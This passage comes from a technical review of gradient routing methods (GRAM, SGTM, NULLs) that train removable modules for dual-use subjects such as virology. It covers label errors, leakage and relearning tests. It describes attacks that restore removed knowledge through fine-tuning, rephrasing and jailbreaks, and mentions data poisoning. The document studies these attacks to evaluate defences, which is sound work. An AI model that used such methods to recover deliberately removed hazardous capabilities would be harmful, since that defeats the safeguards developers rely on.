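| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| LoRA on a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

GRAM came very close to the five filtered models with a single training run. Its ratio on deleted topics was 0.77, and filtering did no better, even though the filtered models had never trained on those topics. A model can still partly predict a children's story about aliens without training on any, because most of what it needs is the same as for any other children's story.

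The difference is easier to see in the generated stories. One prompt describes a boy, Samuel, who wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound. GRAM continued the story with a small glowing alien in the yard when the alien module was on, and had Samuel see tiny robots working in the fields when the module was off.

Roland and colleagues tested the two settings on the same stories. When the core never learned from the four topics, the ratio was 0.88 on kept topics and 0.69 on deleted ones. When it always learned from them, the ratios rose to 1.04 and 0.89. Freezing the core therefore improves removal but weakens the full model, much as in SGTM.

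The setting for random modules works best at intermediate values. When the program never switched a module on during general stories, the ratio on those stories was 0.98 with the modules off but 0.87 with one on, because the modules had not been trained on general text. When it always switched one on, the core came to depend on having a module, and the ratio with the modules off fell to 0.79. With the setting between 0.4 and 0.8, both ratios were about 0.93. Roland and colleagues recommend 0.3 to 0.5 for the first setting and 0.2 to 0.5 for the second.

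They also increased the number of topics with modules from 4 to 20 while keeping those topics' combined share of the training text at 20%. Results on general stories and kept topics barely changed, but removal became slightly worse. Each topic had less text, so its module had less to learn.

#### Comparison with DEMix

DEMix, the 2021 design with a separate expert for each domain, did badly in this test. Its experts cannot use what the others learn, so an expert for a small topic has to learn ordinary English from that topic's stories alone. GRAM avoids this problem because it uses the core for every prediction.

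DEMix may have scored very low on general stories partly because of how the comparison was set up. DEMix uses only one expert at a time, and in four of the five settings the developer keeps one topic, so the general stories may have gone to an expert trained on that topic alone. DEMix's general expert wrote coherent stories in the published samples. Its topic experts would probably do better with more text, and Roland and colleagues attribute the poor results to the imbalance between the general data and the small topics. They left DEMix out of their larger experiments.

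#### Results on dual-use subjects

The next model had 800 million parameters and was trained on about 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. The four sensitive subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each subject made up about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. Roland and colleagues included ordinary scientific papers in the general text so that the core would learn how papers are formatted. Otherwise, a module that seemed to hold only virology might also have held the format of journal articles.

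The core learned from half of the batches on sensitive subjects, and a random module was active on a fifth of the general batches. On general text and deleted subjects, GRAM again gave roughly the same results as filtering, and it did somewhat better on kept subjects. LoRA adapters on a filtered model did about as well. Filtering needed five training runs and five separate models, while GRAM and LoRA each used as much computation as one ordinary run.

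Roland and colleagues also scaled a module's output gradually from zero to full strength. As they did, the model's ability in the module's subject rose to the ordinary model's level, and its performance on general text stayed the same.

#### Keeping the gradients separate in large batches

In large training runs, a batch often doesn't fit in memory, so the program splits it into several smaller batches, adds up their gradients and then updates the weights once.

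Because a program can't separate gradients after adding them up, Roland and colleagues trained most of their models with the same subject and routing for all the small batches in an update. They later found a better solution, which mixes subjects within an update but freezes the right parts of the network for each small batch. To freeze a module, the program runs it with detached copies of its weights:

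```python
def run_frozen(module, x):
    weights = {n: p.detach() for n, p in module.named_parameters()}
    return torch.func.functional_call(module, weights, (x,))
```

The output is unchanged, and gradients still pass through the module to earlier layers but don't accumulate on the module's own weights.

In a model with 200 million parameters, this change raised GRAM's compute ratio on kept subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and its ratio on general text from 0.94 to 0.99. Removal was about as effective as before. These results come from a single run, and Roland and colleagues have not confirmed why the effect is so large. They suspect that the older approach diluted the small modules' gradients with gradients from general text. The newer version is probably the better starting point for reproducing the method.

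#### Results at larger scale

To test how model size affects the method, Roland and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They increased the general text with model size, from about 1 billion to 99 billion tokens, and kept the sensitive text at 1% of the general text. GRAM, filtering and LoRA performed similarly across this range. As the models grew, the compute ratio on deleted subjects fell for all three methods, while general performance held steady.

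Their explanation is that a small model improves on a specialist subject mostly by learning language in general, which it can do from any text. A large model has already learned that, so more of its improvement comes from facts found only in the specialist text. A larger model therefore loses a greater share of its improvement when that text, or the module that learned from it, is removed.

This trend is relative to an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues point out that, in absolute terms, the larger models were still better at the deleted subjects than the smaller ones. A developer who needs a model to fall below a fixed level of skill in virology can't assume that scale will help.

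The evidence is least certain for the largest models. Roland and colleagues trained three models per method at each smaller size, but only one per method at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters. At 5 billion, GRAM did unexpectedly well on virology, the kept subject. They traced this to the change in how they handled gradients. At smaller sizes, they had drawn sensitive text three or four times as often to compensate for a weaker method, and they kept doing so after switching to the stronger one.

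#### Combining modules

A developer can switch four modules on or off independently, which gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model. Filtering would need a separate training run for each. Roland and colleagues report results for six of the 16: no modules, each module alone, and all four together. With all four on, the model predicted virology papers as well as it did with only the virology module on, although training never used that combination. Adding the outputs of four LoRA adapters made the results worse on every subject. Roland and colleagues don't report results for pairs or groups of three, but these should be easier than all four at once.

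When GRAM was published in July 2026, Anthropic had not applied it to any production model and was not sure it ever would, according to the company's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. One reason for caution is that the experiments measured how well the models predict text and did not test practical tasks. Roland and colleagues also expect that building GRAM into a production system would take considerable work and add complexity that developers may prefer to avoid.

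### NULLs: a removable part for every source

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (NULLs) was developed at the same time as GRAM and divides knowledge much more finely. Its main experiment treated each of about six million Wikipedia articles as a separate source that a developer might later have to remove. Giving each article its own module would be impossible, so the articles share neurons.

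The model had 1 billion parameters. Each MLP layer had 500 shared neurons, which were always active, and a pool of 8,000 others called sinks. Each article activated its own pseudo-random set of 100 sinks. Each sink was therefore active for about 1 in 80 articles, or about 75,000 articles, but two articles shared only about one sink on average.

The shared neurons learn from every article without a gradient mask, and the separation comes from interference. A fact that appears in one article sends gradients to both the shared neurons and that article's sinks. Updates from all the other articles constantly disturb the shared neurons but affect the sinks far less, so the sinks learn the fact first. Once the model predicts the fact well, little gradient remains for the shared neurons to learn it, and any trace of it there fades. A fact that many articles repeat stays in the shared neurons because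 it is constantly reinforced there.

To remove an article, the developer stops the model from using that article's selection of sinks. In the tests, the researchers switched on the selection of the most similar other article instead. The model then lost most of the facts that appeared only in the removed article but kept those that also appeared in other articles, closely matching a model retrained without the article. Two standard unlearning methods damaged the shared facts about as quickly as the facts found only in the removed article. On four general benchmarks, the NULLs model averaged 56.0% and an ordinary model of the same size averaged 55.5%, a difference within the margin of error.

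Keeping the shared facts would be a disadvantage for a subject such as virology. Thousands of articles mention how viruses enter cells, so the shared neurons would learn this, and removing the articles one at a time would not remove that knowledge. To make it removable, a developer would have to define all virology text as one source before training. The researchers did something similar with the Harry Potter books, treating them as one source among about 5,000 clusters of web pages. With the books' sinks off, the model predicted their text no better than a model that had never trained on them.

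Even then, NULLs would rely on interference to keep virology out of the shared neurons, while GRAM can also freeze its core. Roland and colleagues suggest that freezing the core should give better isolation, but nobody has compared the two methods directly. NULLs looks better suited to copyright or privacy requests, where a developer has to remove one document but has good reason to keep what the others say. It can only remove sources the developer defined before training.

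### When filtering or LoRA does as well

Filtering is enough if a developer wants a single model without the subject and can label the text reliably. In the experiments on stories and dual-use subjects, GRAM and filtering performed about equally on general text and on deleted subjects when all the text had labels. On Wikipedia, filtering out biology articles gave better general knowledge than SGTM for the same computation. Filtering also works with any training program and leaves no sensitive module that someone might leak or steal. However, the computation it requires grows with the number of model versions.

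When a developer needs several versions of a model, the main alternative to GRAM is LoRA on a filtered model. Roland and colleagues compared the two using much larger adapters than usual, with a rank of about 128 for an 800-million-parameter model, so that each adapter had as many parameters as a GRAM module. They also mixed general text into the adapters' training. With these choices, LoRA performed about as well as GRAM in models of up to 5 billion parameters. LoRA needs no special pretraining beyond filtering, and a developer can add an adapter for a new subject later, as long as the original filter removed that subject.

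LoRA adapters combined poorly in these tests, so a vetted laboratory that needs both virology and nuclear physics might need a separate adapter trained on both. LoRA also removed far less knowledge than GRAM when half of the training text had no labels, because the filtered model had already learned from the sensitive text that the filter missed.

The amount of sensitive text may also matter. Each subject had few tokens and the models trained on them briefly, conditions that Roland and colleagues say favour LoRA. With billions of tokens on a subject, an adapter might run out of capacity, but so could a GRAM module of the same size unless the core learned part of the material.

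## Labelling the text to route, and what happens when labels are wrong

Most of the experiments so far relied on a correct label for every piece of training text. With a real corpus, a developer has to decide how large a unit to label, find an affordable way to label billions of units, and accept that some labels will be wrong. Text that the labelling misses does less harm in gradient routing than in data filtering.

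### Tokens, passages, documents or datasets

The smallest unit to label is the token. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related tokens wherever they occurred in the training text of their 0.7-billion-parameter model, including " virus", " influenza", "PCR", " cell" and " vaccine". A list like this takes minutes to write, but it ignores context, and a sentence about growing a pathogen may contain none of the 20 tokens.

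Document labels can take context into account, but one document often covers several subjects. For their Wikipedia model, Shilov and colleagues labelled each article with its highest-scoring topic out of 64. An article about a biologist could be labelled as biography even if it explains a lot of biology. Rathi and Radford found that models learn effectively from short runs of tokens inside documents. A developer who uses document labels to capture those runs must also include a lot of the harmless text around them.

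Labelling passages rather than whole documents is a compromise. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* scores long documents in chunks and rejects the whole document if any chunk looks hazardous. A routing program could use the same scores to route only the flagged chunks, but it would miss an instruction such as "repeat this for two days" if the text explaining what to repeat is in an earlier chunk.

Roland and colleagues labelled whole datasets. Their virology text was a collection of papers from a biomedical repository, and their cybersecurity text was every paper they drew from three subject categories, including networking and operating systems. Labelling this way takes almost no work, but any virology elsewhere in the corpus counts as general text. The general text included 13.4 billion tokens of educational web pages. If 0.3% of those tokens concerned virology, they would amount to about 40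 million tokens, as many as the whole virology dataset.

### How developers make labels, and how often they err

Labelling documents with a word list takes the least compute. *Deep Ignorance* built its list by having a language model extract technical terms from about 15,000 papers related to hazardous biology, then confirm that each term was relevant to biological risk. The researchers kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences in their labelled biology papers were in hazardous ones. The final list has 6,178 terms, from "filoviruses" to "bioinformatics", and flags any document that contains at least two.

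Shilov and colleagues cite this work for a hazardous-biology classifier with 44% precision (the share of flagged documents that are hazardous) at 98% recall (the share of hazardous documents that are flagged). These figures are for the word list alone, the first stage of the filter. On the test set of about 30,000 documents, just over a third of them hazardous, these rates mean that the list caught about 10,600 hazardous documents, missed about 200 and wrongly flagged about 13,500 harmless ones.

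Neither figure applies directly to the open web. The researchers drew the test set's web pages from pages that the list had already flagged, which made precision look worse; without those pages, it was 58%. This also made recall look better, because the test set could not include web pages that the list had missed. Most of the hazardous test documents were scientific papers, or a language model's rewrites of papers as lectures, exams and articles, so the 98% recall is weak evidence that the list would catch a forum post written in slang.

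The second stage of the filter is a topic classifier, a small language model fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents. It rejects a document if any chunk scores above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, a very cautious threshold. Even so, it cleared nearly half of the documents the word list had flagged in the data for the last training phase.

A large language model can also judge documents directly from a written description of the subject, but running it on a whole corpus takes too much computation. In *Deep Ignorance*, judging about 75,000 web pages with a 70-billion-parameter model took roughly two-thirds as much computation as running the small classifier on some 35 million documents. The paper used the large model's judgements to train the small classifier.

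Another option is a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input instead of the text. It could score each token in context, and the score could set how strongly the program routes that token, since the weights in a gradient route can take any value. None of the experiments below used a probe.

A filter must keep or discard each document, so a developer who lowers its threshold to catch more virology also discards more harmless text. With SGTM, a developer can instead set two thresholds and leave documents that score between them unlabelled.

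### Why not filter out the labelled text?

If a developer can label virology well enough to route it, the same labels could be used to filter it out. With perfect labels, this objection is sound unless the developer also wants a version of the model that knows virology. Real labels are incomplete, however, and the two methods treat the missed text differently. A filtered model keeps whatever it learns from that text, while gradient routing can draw much of the learning into the removable region. Cloud and colleagues explain this effect, absorption, in three steps:

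1. Labelled virology text trains the region, which develops features that are useful for virology in general.
2. The region also takes part in predictions on unlabelled virology text, so the model's errors on that text are smaller.
3. Smaller errors produce smaller gradients, so the rest of the network learns less about virology.

A model with two weights is enough to show the effect. Let r be an ordinary weight and f a removable one. On virology text the model predicts r + f, the correct answer is 1, and the loss is

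$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(r + f - 1)^2$$

The weights r and f both start at 0. A labelled example updates only f, and an unlabelled one updates both. The gradient for each weight is r + f − 1, so with a learning rate of 0.5, each step moves every weight it updates by half of the remaining error.

| Step | r | f | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After a labelled example | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
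| After an unlabelled example | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| After deleting f | 0.25 | – | 0.25 |

After the second example the prediction is correct, so further unlabelled copies change nothing. A filtered model never trains on the labelled example and has only the weight r. Unlabelled copies move r to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on towards 1, so the model eventually learns what the filter was meant to keep out.

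The order of the examples matters. If the unlabelled one comes first, both weights move to 0.5, the error disappears and the labelled example changes nothing. Deleting f then leaves r at 0.5. If two labelled examples come before the unlabelled one, f reaches 0.75 first, and r ends at 0.125. This suggests putting plenty of labelled text at the start of training, though none of the experiments below tested the order.

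In this small model, unlabelled text always gives r and f equal gradients. In a real network, a signal passes through several weights in a row, and each weight's gradient depends on the strength of the other weights along the path. Once labelled text has strengthened a path through the region, later virology text should tend to produce larger gradients there. Cloud and colleagues likewise suggest that absorption may amplify the features that cause it.

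### Missing labels in stories and a grid world

Cloud and colleagues tested Expand, Route, Ablate with incomplete labels by hiding the labels on some of the stories about trees and treating those stories as retain data. Whenever labels were missing, the method raised the loss on tree stories more than filtering did, and this difference persisted after brief retraining on 64 tree stories. Some of the extra loss probably reflects the general damage that remained after ablation and repair.

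DEMix did far worse. Unless every tree story had a label, deleting its forget expert made the model better at predicting tree stories. In the small model, DEMix predicts an unlabelled story with r alone instead of r + f, so r rises towards 1, as it does in the filtered model. The retain expert also trained on far more text than the forget expert, which trained only on the labelled tree stories, so the retain expert became better at predicting even tree stories.

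Labels can also be too narrow. The 20 virology tokens in the larger model covered only a small part of virology's vocabulary. Cloud and colleagues deleted the region, repaired the model with a little general text and then retrained it on two biology papers. Its loss on other biology papers was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion, compared with a rise of 0.032 on general web text. When they left the 20 routed tokens out of the measurement, the rise on biology papers was still 0.171, so the effect extended well beyond the listed tokens.

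The grid-walking agent posed a harder problem because it could tell when a label was available. It was supposed to reach diamond squares and avoid ghost squares, but labels showing which kind it had reached were available in only some episodes. The agent's input showed which squares were under observation. Ordinary training taught it to avoid ghosts on observed squares and head for nearby ghosts on unobserved ones. With gradient routing and 5% of squares under observation, the expert for diamonds performed about as well as the other methods did with six times as many observed squares.

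### Undiscovered Spanish text

Shilov and colleagues tested missing labels in their bilingual model by moving a growing share of the Spanish stories from the forget group to the unlabelled group. Filtering failed quickly, as the loss on Spanish dropped sharply once the filter missed even a few stories. The loss fell more slowly with SGTM and the 2024 method. SGTM kept the highest loss on Spanish at every error rate above zero, though its loss on English was higher than with filtering.

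The SGTM experiments also simulated false alarms by adding English stories to the forget group. In SGTM, these stories train only the Spanish region, so the model loses what it learned from them when the developer deletes that region. Filtering discards them before training. Across the full range of error rates, SGTM almost always removed more Spanish than filtering did, unless the classifier found every Spanish story. Its advantage was greatest when the classifier found between 40% and 80% of them. SGTM's extra loss on English shrank as the classifier got worse. Routing therefore makes the most sense when good labels are unavailable.

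#### Leakage

Shilov and colleagues also measured leakage, the forget knowledge that ends up in parameters meant for retain data. They trained a series of ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish. From these they could read off how much Spanish an ordinary model needs to reach any given loss. For an SGTM model after ablation,

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{N_{\text{equivalent}}}{N_{\text{unlabelled}}}$$

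where N_unlabelled is the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens it trained on, and N_equivalent is the number that would give an ordinary model the same loss on Spanish. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model saw 144 million such tokens and did as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000. Its leakage was therefore about 0.7%. For filtering, leakage is 100% by definition.

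In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. Larger models consistently leaked less across the four sizes tested, from 8 to 64 million parameters. Shilov and colleagues contrast this with research on data poisoning (planting harmful examples in training data). That research found that the number of bad examples needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow, which would mean that larger models need more accurate filters.

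The leakage figures may be too low because Shilov and colleagues left out their usual output correction for this measurement, which could have inflated the loss on Spanish and made leakage look smaller. The larger models also trained on more text, including more labelled Spanish, so model size may not be the only cause of the trend. A lower leakage rate can still mean more leaked knowledge in total, since 1% of a billion missed tokens is more than 2% of a hundred million.

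#### Gradient sizes

To look for absorption more directly, Shilov and colleagues compared the unmasked gradients from Spanish and English stories. They divided the size of each gradient by the size of the weights it would change, to compare the small Spanish region with the rest of the network. By this measure, Spanish stories mainly affected the Spanish region, and English stories the other weights. The Spanish region also received much larger gradients from Spanish than from English.

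The other weights received gradients of much more similar size from the two languages, only slightly larger from English. This is hard to reconcile with leakage of 2% or less, and Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size. They made these measurements on a model trained with perfect labels, so the results support absorption in a network whose knowledge is already separated, but don't show how the separation develops when labels are missing from the start. Gradient sizes followed a different pattern in the GRAFT experiments, which used reinforcement learning.

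### GRAM with half the labels removed

Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training text for a 400-million-parameter GRAM model, using the same four dual-use subjects as before. On unlabelled batches, they switched on and trained the core and all four modules. They reasoned that the relevant module can then learn from a batch even if the developer doesn't know which module is relevant. For filtering and LoRA, they treated unlabelled text as general text.

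With all modules deleted, GRAM's compute ratio on the sensitive subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. On general text, the ratio was 0.96 for GRAM and 0.99 for filtering. These are averages over three training runs per method, and the gap on sensitive subjects is far larger than the variation between runs.

Roland and colleagues had to change GRAM's design to get this result. They reduced each module from about a tenth of the width of an ordinary MLP layer to 1.25%, and the core to 95%. They reported results only with every module deleted, so the experiment doesn't show whether such small modules, trained with half the labels, would give a vetted laboratory a model that is good at virology. They believe absorption explains GRAM's advantage but have not tested this directly.

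### Mistakes that are not random

In the Spanish and GRAM tests, researchers hid labels at random, so the unlabelled text closely resembled the labelled text. Real classifiers make more systematic mistakes. They are most likely to miss virology in an unusual form, such as a laboratory procedure inside a memoir, or in wording chosen to avoid detection. Absorption should be weaker for this text because the features in the removable region may hardly respond to it.

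The two-weight model can include this. Suppose that the region responds to missed text only a fraction s as strongly as to labelled text, so the prediction on missed text is r + sf. After one labelled example and enough missed ones for learning to stop, the ordinary weight is

$$r = \frac{1 - 0.5s}{1 + s^2}$$

If s is 1, the missed text is just like the labelled text, and r is 0.25 as before. If s is 0.5, r is 0.6, and if s is 0.2, r is 0.87. If s is 0, the region plays no part and r is 1, so routing does no better than filtering.

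It's also dangerous for a classifier to confidently label harmful text as harmless. SGTM switches the removable region off for text labelled as certainly harmless, and GRAM usually does the same with its modules. If virology gets into this group, the core has to predict it without the region, and r climbs towards 1 as it did with DEMix. Neither method's experiments measured the effect of this mistake, because the confident group in the tests with Spanish contained only English, and the remaining labels in GRAM's half-labelled test were accurate. A developer should probably check this group more carefully than any other, and can keep it small.

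Roland and colleagues list non-random label errors as an open question. The closest evidence comes from Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, which used labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier and added no artificial errors. SGTM outperformed the strict filter in that experiment, and they take this as a sign that SGTM is robust to natural label errors.

But they used the same classifier to choose the biology articles for the test set. If it consistently labels some kind of biology as another topic, that material is missing from both the test and the labelled training data. The test therefore measures how well the model forgot the biology that the classifier recognizes, and could miss what the model learned from the rest. Wikipedia's editors also have no reason to disguise an article's subject. To test whether routing works on text that classifiers miss, researchers would need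 documents that people selected without using the classifier, including some written to evade it.

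## Testing whether the capability has been removed

After ablation, an evaluator first measures the model's loss on held-out virology text (the forget data) and held-out general text (the retain data). The virology loss should rise, but it will also rise if the ablation has damaged the whole model. In that case, the loss on general text will rise too. A model trained without virology provides a baseline for how high the virology loss should be.

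### Reading a table of losses

The virology experiment by Cloud and colleagues shows how much the result depends on when the evaluator measures it. They trained a 0.7-billion-parameter model on about 13 billion tokens of educational web text and roughly half of a collection of biology papers that accompanies WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The 20 virology-related tokens updated 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers, and the other neurons in those layers learned almost nothing from them.

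After training, they set the 80 neurons in each layer to zero. The repair took 32 training steps on general web text, about 4.2 million tokens, and the retraining on two biology papers took 20 steps. The last column of the table gives the lowest losses during retraining, measured on text not used for retraining.

| Test text | Before ablation | After ablation | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
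| Biology papers | 2.596 | 4.283 (+1.687) | 2.778 (+0.182) |
| Biology papers, without the 20 routed tokens | 2.567 | 4.205 (+1.638) | 2.738 (+0.171) |
| General web text | 2.925 | 4.864 (+1.939) | 2.957 (+0.032) |

Immediately after ablation, the loss had risen more on general text than on biology, so an evaluator who measured only then would conclude that the deletion had broken the model without affecting biology in particular. The larger effect on biology appears only in the last column. The rise of 0.182 in biology loss means that the model gives the correct token a probability about 17% lower than before, on a geometric average, compared with about 3% lower on general text.

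The table has no column for the model after repair but before retraining on biology, so it doesn't show how much of the biology the model recovered from the two papers. It may have recovered some during the repair, since educational web text can include biology. There is also no filtered model for comparison, so it is hard to tell whether 0.182 is most of what the model had learned from the biology papers or only a small part.

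### Suppressed words and missing knowledge

A model can have a high loss on virology text because it has learned to assign certain words a low probability, even if it retains the information needed to predict them. The middle row of the table shows that the 20 routed tokens alone don't explain the higher loss, but the model might have learned to assign other words a low probability too.

Calibration, the output correction that Shilov and colleagues train after ablation, covers the whole vocabulary. It adds a number b to the model's score z for each token v:

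$$p(v \mid x) = \frac{\exp(z_v(x) + b_v)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u(x) + b_u)}$$

They freeze the rest of the model and train these 50,257 numbers to minimize the loss on forget data plus 100 times the loss on retain data. The large weight keeps the correction from improving the forget loss at the expense of the retain loss. Filtered models, which never trained on the forget data, get the same correction so that the comparison is fair.

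Suppose a model gave "virus" a probability of 0.5 wherever it was the right word, and ablation then divided the odds by 1,000 everywhere. The probability is now about 0.001 and the loss is 6.9. Adding 6.9 to the score for "virus" multiplies the odds by 1,000 and brings the probability back to 0.5, so ablation hadn't removed the information about where the word belongs. A model without that information gives "virus" the same low probability everywhere. If the word is correct at one position in 100, calibration can at best raise that probability to 0.01, for a loss of 4.6.

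Calibration can miss suppression that depends on context, because b has the same value everywhere. If a model avoids "virus" only in scientific papers, no single value of b will correct this without making the word too likely in other text.

An average can also hide how the loss is distributed. If 95 of 100 tokens have a loss of 2 and the other five have a loss of 22, the model still predicts nearly all of the text well, but the average is 3, the same as if every token had a loss of 3. Shilov and colleagues plotted the loss of every token in their biology test set and found that SGTM had moderately raised the loss on many tokens, so a few extreme values did not account for the average.

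Roland and colleagues looked at individual sentences, including one about how herpes simplex virus lies dormant. Without the virology module, GRAM's loss rose on words where one would expect missing virology knowledge to show up, such as "latency", "expression" and "viral", but hardly changed on grammatical words and general vocabulary. However, they chose the sentences as illustrations, and they saw the same pattern with MaxEnt, an unlearning method whose effects further training largely reversed. A token-by-token check can therefore show which predictions got worse, but not whether the knowledge is gone or only suppressed.

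### Why suppressed knowledge returns quickly

The relearning test checks whether the capability has been removed. The evaluator fine-tunes the ablated model on some forget data and measures how quickly its loss falls on other forget data. If the knowledge is still in the network, a little fine-tuning should restore much more of it than the training examples contain.

A small model shows why. Suppose that its output for fact i is s·wᵢ and the correct output is always 1. Each weight wᵢ stores one fact, and s is a switch that all the facts share. The loss on one fact and its gradients are

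$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(s w_i - 1)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial s} = (s w_i - 1)\,w_i, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = (s w_i - 1)\,s$$

If a developer suppresses the facts by setting s to 0, every wᵢ is still 1. The gradient for s is −1 and the gradient for wᵢ is 0. One step on a single fact, with a learning rate of 1, moves s back to 1 and restores every fact, including those the attacker never had.

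If the facts are absent, s is 1 and every wᵢ is 0. The gradient for s is then 0 and the gradient for wᵢ is −1, so one step of training on fact i teaches the model only that fact. The attacker needs data for each of the other facts. The evaluator therefore has to test on text that was not part of the fine-tuning, because the two models look the same on the fact used for training.

Unlearning methods that start from a fully trained model often work like the switch. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) scrambles the model's internal activations on forget text and holds them in place on retain text:

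$$L = \lVert h_\theta(x_f) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert h_\theta(x_r) - h_0(x_r) \rVert^2$$

Here h_θ is the output of a chosen layer, h₀ is that layer's output before unlearning, u is a random direction, c is a fixed length, and x_f and x_r are forget and retain text. In the version that Shilov and colleagues tested, RMU changed only the MLP weights in three of the model's 16 blocks, so anything the other 13 blocks had learned about biology was left unchanged.

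MaxEnt works on the output instead. It trains the model to spread probability as evenly as possible over the vocabulary on forget text, and adds a loss on retain text to preserve other abilities.

### Relearning results for gradient routing

Cloud and colleagues tested removal on children's stories, with every story about trees labeled. RMU had the highest loss on tree stories at first, but retraining on 64 of them undid most of its effect. The 2024 method, Expand, Route, Ablate (ERA), had a higher loss than RMU after this retraining, but the two were about equal once the researchers corrected for the general damage from ablation. Filtering resisted retraining best. Applying RMU after ERA worked better than either method alone.

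SGTM did much better than RMU at resisting attempts to restore the biology capability. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of their Wikipedia models on an equal mix of biology and other articles until the loss on biology matched that of an ordinary model trained on everything.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps to recover | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
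| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |

The original training set had about 137 million tokens of biology. Recovering the loss took two thirds of that amount after SGTM, which is close to teaching the subject from scratch, and about a tenth after RMU.

A damaged model may also relearn slowly because it is worse at everything. The SGTM model ended training with a slightly higher loss on general knowledge than the filtered models, so Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, whose general loss was about as high. In this comparison, the SGTM model took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered model. Its loss fell faster at first, which they take as a sign that SGTM had removed some of the biology only superficially.

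To test GRAM, Roland and colleagues gave the attacker a fixed amount of text and recorded the lowest loss the model reached. In the test on children's stories, the attacker received 128 passages from each deleted topic. The table shows compute ratios, with the ordinary model at 1.

| Method | Deleted topics | After retraining on them |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 |
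| LoRA on a filtered model | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The filtered models had no hidden knowledge of these topics, so their rise of 0.09 shows how much a model can learn from the passages alone. GRAM also rose by 0.09, while MaxEnt rose by 0.14 and nearly matched the ordinary model. The 800-million-parameter models gave a similar result on virology and the other dual-use subjects when trained on about half a million tokens per subject for up to 200 passes.

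GRAM's resistance to relearning depends on how often the core learns from sensitive text. After retraining, the ratio on deleted topics was 0.78 when the core had never learned from sensitive text and 0.97, about as high as MaxEnt's, when it always had. A removable module therefore doesn't guarantee resistance, and a developer who lets the core learn more from sensitive text to improve the full model should run the relearning test again.

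### How the choice of attack affects the result

As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, retraining restored less of the deleted subjects, both with GRAM and with filtering. Anthropic describes attacks as becoming relatively harder and more expensive with scale. Part of the trend must come from the attack becoming relatively weaker, because Roland and colleagues kept the attacker's text at about half a million tokens per subject while the training data grew. By their figures for the training data, this was roughly 22% of the smallest ordinary model's training text on a subject and 0.2% of the largest's. They describe the attack as a model of a limited adversary, and expect even filtered models to recover partially under a larger attack.

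The number of tokens needed also varies greatly between experiments. Glarou and Jaggi tried to keep medical knowledge out of models with up to about 1 billion parameters. They measured how much text from PubMed, an archive of medical papers, each model needed to match the PubMed loss of an unfiltered model. Their method, DETER, trains on filtered text, but every 50 steps it takes one step that raises the loss on some of the medical documents the filter removed. The table gives results for the largest models. The middle columns show how far each model's loss on correct exam answers exceeded the unfiltered model's before any attack.

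| Method | Biology answers | Medical answers | PubMed tokens to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +0.44 | +1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | +1.01 | +3.04 | 0.23 million |
| RMU on the filtered model | +1.13 | +4.69 | 0.15 million |
| DETER | +0.59 | +4.09 | 2.09 million |

Document filtering withstood 100,000 tokens of the attacker's training here, compared with 85 million or more on Wikipedia. The target was probably much easier to reach, because the unfiltered model had learned its medicine from web pages, while the attacker trained on the same kind of papers as the test and could gain a lot just from their style. Glarou and Jaggi also searched for the learning rate and schedule that restored the capability fastest in each model. Token counts are useful for comparing methods within one experiment, but a developer can't use them to estimate how much text a real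 attacker would need.

Even the ranking of methods can depend on the setup. RMU outlasted document filtering in this experiment, but it had the advantage of starting from a filtered model. In Rathi and Radford's experiments with 1.8-billion-parameter models, the model trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model to recover medical capability, and the model trained with placeholders for medical tokens needed 13 times as many. The RMU model started with a much higher medical loss, but that loss dropped almost at once.

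RMU also had the highest loss on medical answers in the table, yet it recovered 14 times faster than DETER. A high loss before an attack therefore does not reliably predict how long the loss will stay high during one. DETER's result also shows that suppression is not always shallow. When suppression continues throughout pretraining, the network may never build the knowledge that an attack could later restore. But DETER's advantage was smaller by another measure, as its loss on medical exam answers matched token filtering's by the end of a longer attack. The experiment did not include gradient routing.

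Fine-tuning on forget data is only one way to recover suppressed knowledge. Shilov and colleagues cite studies that recovered it with rephrased questions, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and even fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. A thorough evaluator would try these too, particularly the last, since customers may accidentally restore the knowledge that way.

### Loss and dangerous skill

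All the results for SGTM and GRAM are losses on text, which don't directly measure whether a model can help someone carry out a dangerous task. Most of the words in a virology paper have little to do with any such task, so a model could predict these papers worse on average and still give correct instructions for the critical step.

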